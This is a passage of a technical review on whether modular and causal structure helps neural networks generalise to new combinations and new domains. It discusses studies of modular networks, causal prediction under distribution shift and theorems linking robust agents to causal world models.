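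Very narrow modules each receive fewer training examples, but this was not why they did worse. When D'Amario and colleagues used ten times as many images of the same combinations on two of their tasks, accuracy on new combinations did not improve.

The benefit was smaller in more complex scenes, where cubes and cylinders swapped colours between training and test. Grouped encoders raised accuracy on the new combinations from 73.2 to 77.3 per cent but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0 to 94.4. Accuracy rose from 40 to 52 per cent on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89 to 79 per cent on questions about whether two shapes matched. D'Amario and colleagues also supplied the correct arrangement for each question and chose the groups by hand, which is help that a learner would not normally get.

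### Modules that compete for input

Recurrent independent mechanisms, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, leave more of the organisation to training. The network has several modules with separate weights and memories. At each time step it does three things:

1. It scores how relevant the current input is to each module and activates the few with the highest scores.
2. Each active module updates its memory by its own rule, while the others keep theirs unchanged.
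3. The active modules read selected information from the rest.

Competition for input is meant to encourage the modules to specialise, and limited communication to keep them specialised. The name refers to the causal principle, but training rewards task performance and does not require any module to match a mechanism in the world.

Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021, *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*) trained the parts of a modular network at two speeds. A fast loop updates the active modules over short stretches of experience, and a slow loop updates the connections that select modules and carry messages between them, over stretches four times as long. The idea is that individual pieces of knowledge may need quick revision, while the way they fit together is more stable.

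They tested the design on agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After training in the easiest environment, the agents faced larger ones without further training. Their success rates were:

| Network | Difficult environment | More difficult environment |
|---|---|---|
| Modules trained at two speeds | 100% | 47% |
| LSTM | 100% | 19% |
| Modules trained at one speed | 89% | 2% |

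The original modular design transferred worse than the ordinary LSTM, so the modules alone did not produce the improvement. Two-speed training also helped an LSTM in a separate experiment, but the transfer test did not include an LSTM trained this way, so it is unclear how much of the advantage depended on combining two-speed training with modules. The test also measures compositional generalisation only indirectly, because a larger room with the same key and door is mainly a longer version of the same problem.

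Disabling modules slowed the trained agent. It needed 192 time steps for 20 episodes with three modules active, 243 with two and 2,179 with one. Madan and colleagues disabled modules at random and did not check whether disabling different modules affected different abilities, so the result does not show whether the modules specialised or just shared the work.

### Which training tasks reveal the modules

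Schug and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, examined when a learner can recover hidden modules from the tasks it is given. They used modular hypernetworks. A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network, and *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) writes the basic form as

φ = Wα,

where φ is the list of generated weights and α is a list of numbers that describes the task. If each column of W holds one module's weights, α gives the amount of each module in the mixture, and a new α is a new combination.

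Schug and colleagues prove that demonstrations of tasks can be enough to identify the modules up to a linear transformation, without the learner having to see exponentially many combinations. Even ten modules that are each on or off allow 1,024 combinations. In experiments that met the theorem's conditions, networks trained on limited data from many tasks also generalised to new combinations in several complex environments.

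The formula indicates that every module must appear in at least one training task, or the learner couldn't infer its weights. There must also be more distinct training tasks than the learner has modules, because otherwise it could store each task as a separate module.

The tasks must connect the modules too, as training images had to connect colours and shapes. Suppose modules 1 and 2 appear only with each other, and so do modules 3 and 4. The order of a network's hidden units doesn't affect its output, so a learner could use one order for the first pair and another for the second. Each pair would work perfectly by itself, but a new task that combined modules 1 and 3 would add together the weights of unrelated units.

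Identification up to a linear transformation also doesn't guarantee that a learner has isolated any of the true modules. For any invertible matrix M, a learner that stores WM in place of W can describe each task by M<sup>−1</sup>α in place of α and generate the same weights. Its modules would then be blends of the true ones, but it could still produce every combination and so satisfy step 6. If one true module later changed, every blend that contained it would have to change too, and the savings predicted by step 5 could disappear.

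A hypernetwork can also fail to combine parts even when its training included each of them. The one in *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) takes a few solved examples of a one-dimensional puzzle and generates weights for a second network, which then has to solve more puzzles of the same kind. Training included mirroring and filling separately, and one of the tests required mirroring followed by filling. The second network almost never got such combinations completely right. It did so more often for single transformations absent from training, so novelty alone doesn't explain the failure. Applying one transformation after another may be a harder kind of combination than mixing weights.

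### Synchrony as a way for modules to communicate

If a designer does not specify how the modules are arranged, the modules need a way to determine which of them should exchange information. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) borrows a mechanism from a disputed hypothesis in neuroscience, that groups of neurons communicate best when they oscillate in step. Its model, SyncNet, has six modules that each receive part of an image, and a seventh that receives only the question and produces the answer.

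Each module j has a message m<sub>j</sub> and a phase z<sub>j</sub>, an arrow of length one that can point in any direction in a six-dimensional space. Module k receives

(1/6) ∑<sub>j≠k</sub> m<sub>j</sub> ⟨z<sub>j</sub>, z<sub>k</sub>⟩,

where ⟨z<sub>j</sub>, z<sub>k</sub>⟩ is 1 if the two phases point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Modules in phase therefore receive each other's messages in full, and modules at right angles receive nothing from each other. Over eight steps, the modules exchange messages and update their contents, and the new contents pull their phases together or push them apart.

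On the questions about letters and digits that Bahdanau and colleagues designed, SyncNet was 72.9 per cent accurate on new pairs when each character had been paired with one other in training, 81.1 per cent with two others and 96.3 per cent with four. These scores were 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the next best model's. With eight or more others, several models did about equally well. On a second task, which required reasoning about up to three objects but involved no new combinations, SyncNet scored 91.9 per cent, below three of the six models in the comparison.

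When Willems and colleagues froze the trained network's phases after the modules had received their parts of the image, accuracy on new pairs fell to chance, so this network depended on its changing phases. But a version trained from scratch to route messages by their content reached 72.5 per cent, almost the same as the original. Willems and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to come from the division into modules rather than synchrony.

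The evidence for that conclusion is limited as well. When Willems and colleagues gave all the modules the same weights, accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent, but this also left the network with fewer parameters, and results varied widely between runs. Swapping the parts of the image that the modules received reduced accuracy to chance, so the modules were not interchangeable. Each module had a learned preference for a region of the image and may have specialised in that region. Willems and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their tests what any module computes.

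SyncNet's lead also depends on which models it was compared with. The comparison left out module networks, which need a hand-built arrangement to succeed on this task, and it also left out MAC. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiments, MAC averaged about 86 per cent accuracy with one partner and 91 per cent with two, well above SyncNet. The two studies trained their models differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

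### Separate inputs that the network mixes again

A more basic objection is that a network may fail to combine parts even when it receives them perfectly separated. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw an image of a blurred spot, given its horizontal and vertical coordinates as separate inputs. Training covered every value of each coordinate but left out all positions in a central square.

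When given a position in the missing square, the networks typically drew several spots. They had memorised the training images and were superimposing those that matched the position's horizontal coordinate on those that matched its vertical one. The inputs already separated the two coordinates, so the networks didn't have to discover them, and the failure must have arisen later in the computation.

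To find out where, Liang and colleagues measured how the activity in each layer responded to small changes in the coordinates x and y. They scored the separation of the two responses as

1 − |g<sub>xy</sub>| / (|g<sub>xx</sub>| + |g<sub>yy</sub>|),

where g<sub>xx</sub> and g<sub>yy</sub> are the strengths of the responses to x and to y, and g<sub>xy</sub> is the overlap between them. A score of 1 means that the two coordinates move the activity in perpendicular directions. The score fell from layer to layer as the networks mixed the coordinates again. Fitting the training images did not require the later layers to keep them apart.

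Two changes helped. The first was to have the network turn each coordinate into its own image-sized pattern before combining the two patterns, with penalties during training to keep them simple. The second was to add vertical stripes for single values of x and horizontal stripes for single values of y to the training data. With these stripes and a small number of spots outside the missing region, the network learned to draw spots inside it.

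Adding stripes to the training images also reduced the amount of data needed. With spots alone, the number of images needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required eight times as many. With both stripes and spots, the total grew only in proportion to the width, and so merely doubled.

The modular networks that did so much better than other designs on unfamiliar examples in the work of Qian and colleagues also kept two inputs in separate pathways until a later stage. The target functions had the form

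f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = χ[ψ<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + ψ<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>)],

where χ, ψ<sub>1</sub> and ψ<sub>2</sub> are functions of one variable. A bell-shaped surface fits this form, because e<sup>−(x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)</sup> depends only on the sum of two squares. On this target, each pathway learned a quadratic function of its input. The network had therefore learned the parts themselves, but the designers had also chosen wiring that matched how those parts combine.

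These tasks are very simple, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies would work everywhere. But their counterexample shows that separating the factors at one point in a network does not guarantee compositional generalisation. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which presents a theory of reasoning in language models, also distinguishes recovering reusable skills from training data from the conditions under which those skills combine correctly in new cases.

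### Ordinary networks with varied data

Networks without built-in modules can also learn to combine parts if their training data contain enough different combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations that appeared in training. They found that image models' success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the data, not just the amount.

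The earlier experiments on questions about images fit this finding. D'Amario and colleagues found no benefit from using ten times as many images of the same combinations. In Bahdanau and colleagues' tests, MAC's error rate fell from 14 per cent with one partner to 9 per cent with two and 0.5 per cent with 18, although the number of training examples stayed the same. A larger model is not a reliable substitute for variety either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that tested language models, now several generations old, on translating sentences into formal representations. After fine-tuning, larger models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Performance did improve with size when the models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still did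 better.

Uselis and colleagues also found that as training covered more combinations, the networks' representations became sums of separate components, one for each concept, much like the scores for colours and shapes. They prove that this structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. DINO and CLIP, two image models trained in advance on large datasets, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which Uselis and colleagues take as a sign that the structure was partly present.

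Whether such a network has become modular depends on the definition. If red adds the same component to the representations of a square and a circle, the network has separated colour from shape and reuses its code for red. Saha and colleagues' looser definitions might count this as functional modularity if deleting one component impaired only the corresponding ability. It would not be structural modularity, because the same units and connections could serve both colour and shape. An additive representation also doesn't show whether the network computes colour and shape with separate weights.

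Bahdanau and colleagues' results suggest that a clear division of labour matters most when training offers little variety. In the hardest version of their task, three of 15 MAC networks made almost no errors on new questions. In each of these, one unit focused on the first character in the question and another on the second, without being assigned these roles. Similarly, when training paired each character with only one other, the tree-shaped networks that learned which words to respond to generalised well only if different modules focused strongly on different characters. When each character had two partners, many of these networks generalised well even with a less clear division.

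## Predicting in new domains from causes alone

A model can also be applied to data from a new source, such as another hospital, region or year. Researchers call each source a domain, and domain generalisation means predicting well in a domain that supplied no training data. According to the causal argument, a model should do this by predicting an outcome only from its causes and ignoring every other variable, however useful it was in training.

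The principle of independent mechanisms implies that P(outcome | causes) should stay the same in a new domain that differs only in other mechanisms. A predictor that has learned this distribution is invariant, meaning that the relation it uses holds in all such domains. A predictor that uses effects of the outcome may not be invariant, because the mechanism that produces an effect may change.

### An effect that helps until it changes

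Suppose X<sub>1</sub> causes Y, and Y causes X<sub>2</sub>:

Y = X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>Y</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> = cY + N<sub>2</sub>.

X<sub>1</sub> and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Y could be the severity of a disease, X<sub>1</sub> a risk factor, X<sub>2</sub> a symptom, and c how strongly the symptom responds to the disease. In the training domain, c = 1.

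The best prediction from X<sub>1</sub> alone is X<sub>1</sub> itself, with an expected squared error of 1. The best prediction from both variables is (X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub>)/2, with an error of 0.5, because the symptom carries information about N<sub>Y</sub> that the risk factor lacks. If this second predictor stays fixed and c changes, its error is

(c<sup>2</sup> − 3c + 3)/2.

At c = −1, where the symptom falls as the disease gets worse, the predictor with both variables has an error of 3.5. The causal predictor, which uses X<sub>1</sub> alone, has an error of 1 whatever c is. But the predictor with both variables has the lower error for every c between about 0.38 and 2.62. The symptom's response could therefore lose three-fifths of its strength, or more than double, before the causal predictor did better.

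Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general result. For squared error, the predictor based on the direct causes minimises

max<sub>Q</sub> E<sub>Q</sub>[(Y − f(X))<sup>2</sup>],

where f is the predictor and Q ranges over all the domains that interventions on the features could produce. The data must include every direct cause of Y, and the interventions must leave Y's own mechanism alone. The result limits the largest possible error and says nothing about the error in a typical domain. If c only ever varied between 0.5 and 2, the predictor that used the symptom would win everywhere. Scherrer and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models that used both causes and effects.

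Which mechanism changes matters as much as how many do. The table changes one part of the example at a time and leaves both predictors as they were after training:

| Change in the new domain | Error using X<sub>1</sub> | Error using X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 |
| the variance of X<sub>1</sub> rises to 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the average of N<sub>Y</sub> rises to 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
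| c falls to −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

N<sub>Y</sub> stands for everything else that affects Y, so the third row could describe a hidden cause that is more common in the new domain. The hidden cause affects the symptom but not the risk factor, so the causal predictor's performance drops more. All three changes are as sparse as possible, but only the change to the effect favours the causal predictor.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

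There was already reason for doubt in 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared methods designed for new domains, including some based on causal invariance, on image datasets. None consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. But those methods had to learn which features were stable, and they may have failed because they picked the wrong ones. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand.

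Their 16 tasks use tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Three of the shifts are between regions of the United States and one is between schools. Most of the others are between groups of people, and none is between hospitals or years. Six of the tasks give an idea of the range:

| Outcome to predict | Training domain | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
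|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | rest of the US | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting for president | rest of the US | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | white people | people of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | people of low or normal weight | overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | patients with other insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
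| Correct answer in an online lesson | about 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and a doctor's advice. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their "arguably causal" group adds to these the features that plausibly affect the outcome, including some that the outcome may also affect.

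For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Diet, weight and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis may lead people to change their habits and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

For each set of features, they trained 12 or 23 kinds of model, depending on the task, trying 50 settings for each kind. They chose the settings with the highest accuracy in the training domain, then measured accuracy in both domains.

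Models with all the features were the most accurate in both domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well on every task as models with only the strictly causal ones. On seven tasks, the models with only strictly causal features did little more than give the most common answer every time. The pattern was the same under balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, so it doesn't come from rewarding models for guessing the most common answer.

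On seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than the models with all the features. A smaller loss could have made them useful even if they had started from a lower accuracy, but they lost less on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital. They were stable there because they gave every patient the majority answer, which is no use to a hospital.

The results for effects resemble the symptom example. Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anticausal. Models using only these features did no better in the training domain than always giving the most common answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks.

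Nastl and Hardt also tested five training methods based on causal ideas on the eight tasks with enough training domains. One of these methods, invariant risk minimisation, is designed to learn a representation of the data for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. None of the five improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

### Whether these were the right causes

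Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some features, so they removed the causal features one at a time and, separately, added single features to the arguably causal group. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. No subset clearly beat the full set except on the online lessons, where leaving out the skill a question tested raised accuracy in the new schools. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not support predicting from causes alone.

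These checks handle single mistakes better than many at once. The 23 features in the income task have more than eight million subsets, so a random sample of 500 would almost certainly miss the true set of direct causes.

The strictly causal features may also be indirect causes, whereas the guarantee covers only direct ones. For income they are age, sex, race and place of birth, which presumably have much of their effect through education, occupation and working hours. If people born abroad had different kinds of job in New England than elsewhere, P(income | place of birth) could change even if every job paid the same in both places. The arguably causal features are a fairer test because they include education and occupation. On 15 of the 16 tasks, models using them still lost about as much accuracy between domains as models using all the features.

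Some causes are omitted by design. In the blood pressure task, the training domain contains only people of low or normal weight, the new domain contains only overweight and obese people, and body weight is not among the 18 features. Nastl and Hardt describe obesity as a risk factor for high blood pressure, but a model trained only on the training domain cannot learn its effect. This resembles the third row of the table of errors, where a hidden cause became more common.

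Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that Nastl and Hardt's features do not meet the assumptions of the theory. They re-examined the study's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. They looked at the income, voting and public health insurance tasks, where the gap between causal and full predictors was largest. Many of the largest changes were for features classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these features or lacked data on hidden causes.

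This explains why using all the features worked, since many of the extra ones were stable. But as a defence of causal prediction it risks being circular, because if a feature's instability is enough to show that it is not a proper cause, no data could ever show that causes are unstable. Another possible explanation is that the mechanism that sets income differs between regions.

Machlanski and colleagues support their reply with a small simulation in which

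y = ax + s(b<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + …) + noise.

The paper calls x the causal feature and the r's non-causal. In training, s = 1. The predictor with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and the predictor with x alone did better when s switched to −1. But the r's appear in the equation that produces y, so if that equation is read as a mechanism, they are causes too, and the switch changes the mechanism for y. The simulation shows the value of stable features, whether or not they are causes.

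### Mild shifts and worst cases

Another reply is that the shifts were too mild to reveal an advantage from using only causes. Nastl and Hardt's simulations partly support this. They generated data from a known graph and shifted the outcome, the features or the hidden common causes by amounts from 0 to 10. Using all the features was best except when a strong shift affected only the effects of the outcome.

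The real tasks also test the guarantee only loosely, because it concerns the worst of many possible domains and each task has a single test set, which sometimes pools several groups. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports both average and worst-domain accuracy for a method that tries to separate causal from anticausal information. The method's average accuracy was only competitive with that of other methods, but its worst-domain accuracy was the highest. Worst-domain accuracy may matter more to someone who must avoid a serious failure in any one hospital. The 16 tasks do not rule out using causal prediction to protect against such failures, but none of them shows it working.

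Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where causal reasoning may help. In the first, researchers trained models on pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals to find those whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. Using the model to send them home would remove the treatment that had protected them, causing a severe distribution shift. Solving the problem requires adding the missing cause, treatment, to the model. Dropping non-causal features would not solve it, because asthma is itself a plausible cause of death from pneumonia and so would remain in the model.

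In the second case, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models that used the raw data became much less accurate. Models kept most of their accuracy when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts chosen by experts. Nastl and Hardt say that this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. The result may only show that it helps to give a variable the same meaning in both record systems.

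### What a few examples from the new domain add

A hospital that adopts a model can often supply some labelled cases. In the symptom example, a predictor that relearned its weights at c = −1 would bring its error back to 0.5, because a reversed symptom is as informative as an ordinary one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how much causal knowledge helps when a learner has many examples from a source domain and a few from the target.

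They first relax the advice to use only causes. Suppose the causal graph is known, as are the mechanisms that have changed, the outcome's mechanism has not changed, and there are no hidden common causes. The best invariant set then contains every feature except the effects whose mechanisms have changed and anything downstream of those effects. In their skin cancer example, a symptom that depends on skin tone may be unreliable in a new population while another symptom remains useful.

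In practice nobody knows all of this, and source data alone can't reveal which mechanisms will differ in the target. Partial knowledge narrows the possibilities to a list of candidate sets, and the target examples have to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Train one linear predictor for each candidate set on the source data.
2. Use half of the target examples to train a predictor from scratch, and discard every candidate that is too far from it. If no candidate is left, use the predictor trained from scratch.
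3. Use the other half to form a combination of the remaining candidates, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat until the list stops shrinking or would become empty.

The second step protects against negative transfer, where source data make the result worse than ignoring them would. Success depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between a candidate and the best one. With M candidates and n target examples, the procedure can match the best candidate if every margin is at least on the order of

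log M / n,

provided that source data are plentiful and the features' distributions do not differ too much. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples may require a margin on the order of 1/√n. With 100 examples and constants ignored, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. When the margin is too small, an algorithm cannot reliably identify the better of only two candidates, even with unlimited source data.

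In the symptom example, the two predictors' errors differ by 2.5 at c = −1, so by the formula a handful of cases should show that the symptom has become misleading. At c = 0.3, the errors are 1 and 1.095. This margin is about 26 times smaller, so choosing between the predictors takes about 26 times as many target examples, though the wrong choice would add only 0.095 to the error.

When the margins are large and one candidate is accurate in the target, learning can require far fewer target examples. Learning a linear predictor from target data alone takes on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable excess error. With good candidates, it takes on the order of d. For 20 features and an excess error of 0.01, that is 20 examples instead of 2,000, again ignoring constants.

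This result is a more precise version of the claim that causal structure reduces the data needed, though it covers only linear regression. The proof works for any list of candidates, wherever they come from. Causal knowledge helps by supplying a list that contains a good candidate, and large shifts make that candidate easier to recognise.

### Why methods fail with few training domains

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study the harder case, where the learner has no target data. They assume that each image or record comes from two hidden factors, one that causes the label and one that varies with the domain. In photographs of animals, these could be the animal's shape and the background. Vuong and colleagues look for a single predictor that is the best possible one in every domain.

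They identify two necessary conditions. The predictor must be optimal in all the training domains, and its internal representation must keep all the information that the input contains about the causal factor. These conditions are not enough to guarantee success. Optimality in training becomes sufficient when any one of the following also holds:

- the representation depends only on the causal factor;
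- the training domains cover every combination of the two factors, such as every animal on every background;
- the predictor is also optimal on altered copies of the data that together include every change that leaves the causal factor intact.

This assumes that the training domains cover every value of the causal factor and that the input identifies the factor well enough to determine the label's probabilities. With only a few training domains, a researcher can't check whether any of the sufficient conditions holds. Vuong and colleagues argue that existing methods promote one of these conditions and may discard causal information that a necessary condition requires in the process. For example, if every training photograph of a camel shows sand, a method that removes everything correlated with sand may also remove the camel's colour. Combining several models makes such losses less likely,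 which would explain why ensembles have done better than most methods designed for new domains.

Vuong and colleagues' model leaves out the situation that caused problems for the causal predictors in the real tasks. Within a domain, the background adds no information about the label once the learner knows the animal, whereas a symptom does add information even when every observed risk factor is known. In the symptom example, the best predictor also differs between c = 1 and c = −1, so no predictor could be the best in every domain. Their conditions therefore suit object recognition better than medical or social data, where many of the available features are effects of the outcome or share hidden causes with it.

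### Whether real shifts touch few mechanisms

Nastl and Hardt's measurements are the closest these studies come to direct evidence on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. For each task, they measured changes in the distribution of the features, the relation between features and outcome, and the frequency of the outcome. All three measured changes were nonzero in every task.

These numbers don't measure how many mechanisms changed. If the new domain has an older population, the distribution of every feature that depends on age may change, although only one mechanism has. The relation between features and outcome can also change while the outcome's own mechanism stays the same, because an effect of the outcome has a new mechanism, as happens when c changes. The scores for this relation range from 0.01 in the task on childhood lead exposure, which has seven features, to about 47 billion in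 a task on intensive-care stays, which has 7,491. They can't sensibly be used to rank the tasks by how sparse their shifts are.

Finding the graphs from the data did not work well either. One standard algorithm selected any features as causes of the outcome in only four of 14 tasks, and for diabetes it selected high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt class as an effect. Another method, invariant causal prediction, searches for all sets of features whose relation to the outcome is stable across training domains, and keeps the features common to all these sets. It selected any features in only one of six tasks. A result with no features is hard to interpret. There may have been no stable set, which would suggest that the outcome's mechanism changed or that a cause was missing, or the domains may have differed so little that many sets were stable and had no feature in common.

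Social science research gives some reason to expect the outcome's own mechanism to change between domains. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California, and they describe such variation as the rule. They connect it to Cartwright's view that causal regularities often hold only within narrow limits. Adding a variable to the graph, perhaps the supply of good teachers, might explain the difference, but as with the carburettor's geometry, this would help only a predictor that had data on that variable.

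Most of the new domains in the 16 tasks are also groups of people, who probably differ in many ways at once. For example, citizens and non-citizens may differ in language, work and access to benefits. Even many simultaneous changes need not hurt an ordinary predictor. Nastl and Hardt observe that if two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome in both, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the other. Almost every feature's distribution could then shift, and a model that used all the features would still not need retraining.

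## Whether good generalisation requires the structure

Each of the 16 prediction tasks tested only one change of domain. A model that had to cope with every possible change might have to learn the causal structure. If so, we could reverse the six-step argument and infer from a model's generalisation that it had learned the structure.

Results of this kind, called selection theorems, start from a guarantee about a system's performance and derive what the system must contain to achieve it. The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it guarantees only that there is an optimal controller whose action is a fixed function of the system's state, which could be as trivial as always taking the same action. This is weaker than the common reading of the theorem, that every good controller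 of a system has a model of that system. Richens and Everitt set out to prove something stronger.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best possible rule for making decisions:

δ = E[U | best rule] − E[U | agent's rule],

where U is the reward. If a correct forecast earns 1, the best possible forecaster is right on 90 per cent of days and an agent is right on 85 per cent, the agent's regret is 0.05.

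The theorem concerns local shifts, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it at a constant or swapping its two values. Suppose an agent has zero regret after every local shift and every random mixture of them. Then, for almost every decision problem of the kind studied, its choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the mechanisms of all the variables that affect the reward, directly or through others. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices give an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

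The proof uses the point at which an agent switches from one choice to another. In the original umbrella example, the resident carries an umbrella with probability 0.9 when it rains. Suppose an agent has to predict, without seeing the weather, whether the resident will carry one. An experimenter makes it rain with probability q and otherwise forces the resident to leave the umbrella at home. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. The probability of an umbrella is then 0.9q, so a perfect agent starts to predict an umbrella when 0.9q passes 0.5, which happens when q is about 0.56. An observer who knew nothing about the resident could recover the 0.9 by dividing 0.5 by the exact switching point.

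Other mixtures reveal the rest of the model:

| With probability q, the experimenter imposes | Otherwise | Switching point | Probability revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | no umbrella | 0.56 | an umbrella, given rain: 0.9 |
| no rain | an umbrella | 0.56 | an umbrella, given no rain: 0.1 |
| nothing | an umbrella | 0.68 | an umbrella in ordinary weather: 0.26 |

Imposing rain changes how often the resident carries an umbrella, so the arrow runs from rain to umbrella. The last row then gives the probability of rain, because 0.2 is the only value that produces 0.26. The agent's choices about umbrellas are enough to reconstruct the whole model, even though it never forecast the weather.

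The observer's estimate is less precise when the agent is less competent. In the first row, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between 0.50 and 0.61, and the estimate could be anything from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this error can hide weak causal links. They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it could recover the causal models from the agents' choices.

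The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward. This covers prediction but excludes most control problems, although they expect the result to extend to those.
- No single decision is best under every distribution of the variables. Otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.
- The variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
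- The observer knows what the variables are and how the reward depends on them.
- The agent has low regret after shifts in any of the variables, including hidden ones.

"Almost every" allows for finely tuned exceptions. For instance, if one variable changes only the spread of another, and the best decision depends only on the second variable's average, the link between them can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

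The last assumption is by far the most demanding. Mixtures of local shifts can produce any joint distribution of the variables, and the proof uses interventions that fix all the variables at once, the opposite of a sparse shift. If step 2 of the argument is right and related tasks differ in few mechanisms, an agent could do well on every task it meets without satisfying the theorem's premise. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts must still learn part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish how much.

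The theorem also limits what training can achieve. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts a label from features that the label causes. Any method that guaranteed low regret after all shifts in the label and features would have to identify from its training data which causes the other. Joint frequencies can't settle this without further assumptions, so no method could give that guarantee from such data alone. Unlabelled examples from the new domain might supply the missing information.

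### Goals with several steps

The next theorem concerns new goals rather than new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. These probabilities make up the world model. The agent sees the current state, does not act at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives goals with up to n sub-goals, and its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

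Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability P. By its first action, the robot must commit itself to one of two outcomes: either at most r of its next 50 pushes will open the door, or more than r will. A competent robot commits to "more than r" when r is small and to "at most r" when r is large, and it switches near r = 50P. An observer who varies r can therefore estimate P from the robot's first actions alone. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

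√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal of fifty pushes has 101 sub-goals, one for the first action and two for each push. If P is 0.3, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect robot and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as a perfect one. If P is 0.01, the error for a perfect robot can be as large as 0.014, which is more than P itself, so even a very competent agent can be badly wrong about rare events.

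No similar result holds for goals that concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such goals even though its choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They also extracted a model from trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random movement, and those trained on longer records could handle longer goals. The average error of the extracted probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the longest goal an agent could handle with low average regret. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the extracted probabilities. The result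 is encouraging, but the environment is tiny, and the extraction method has to query the agent about each transition separately.

The extracted model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. If a state consists of two variables measured at the same moment, the transition probabilities between states generally don't show whether one variable causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

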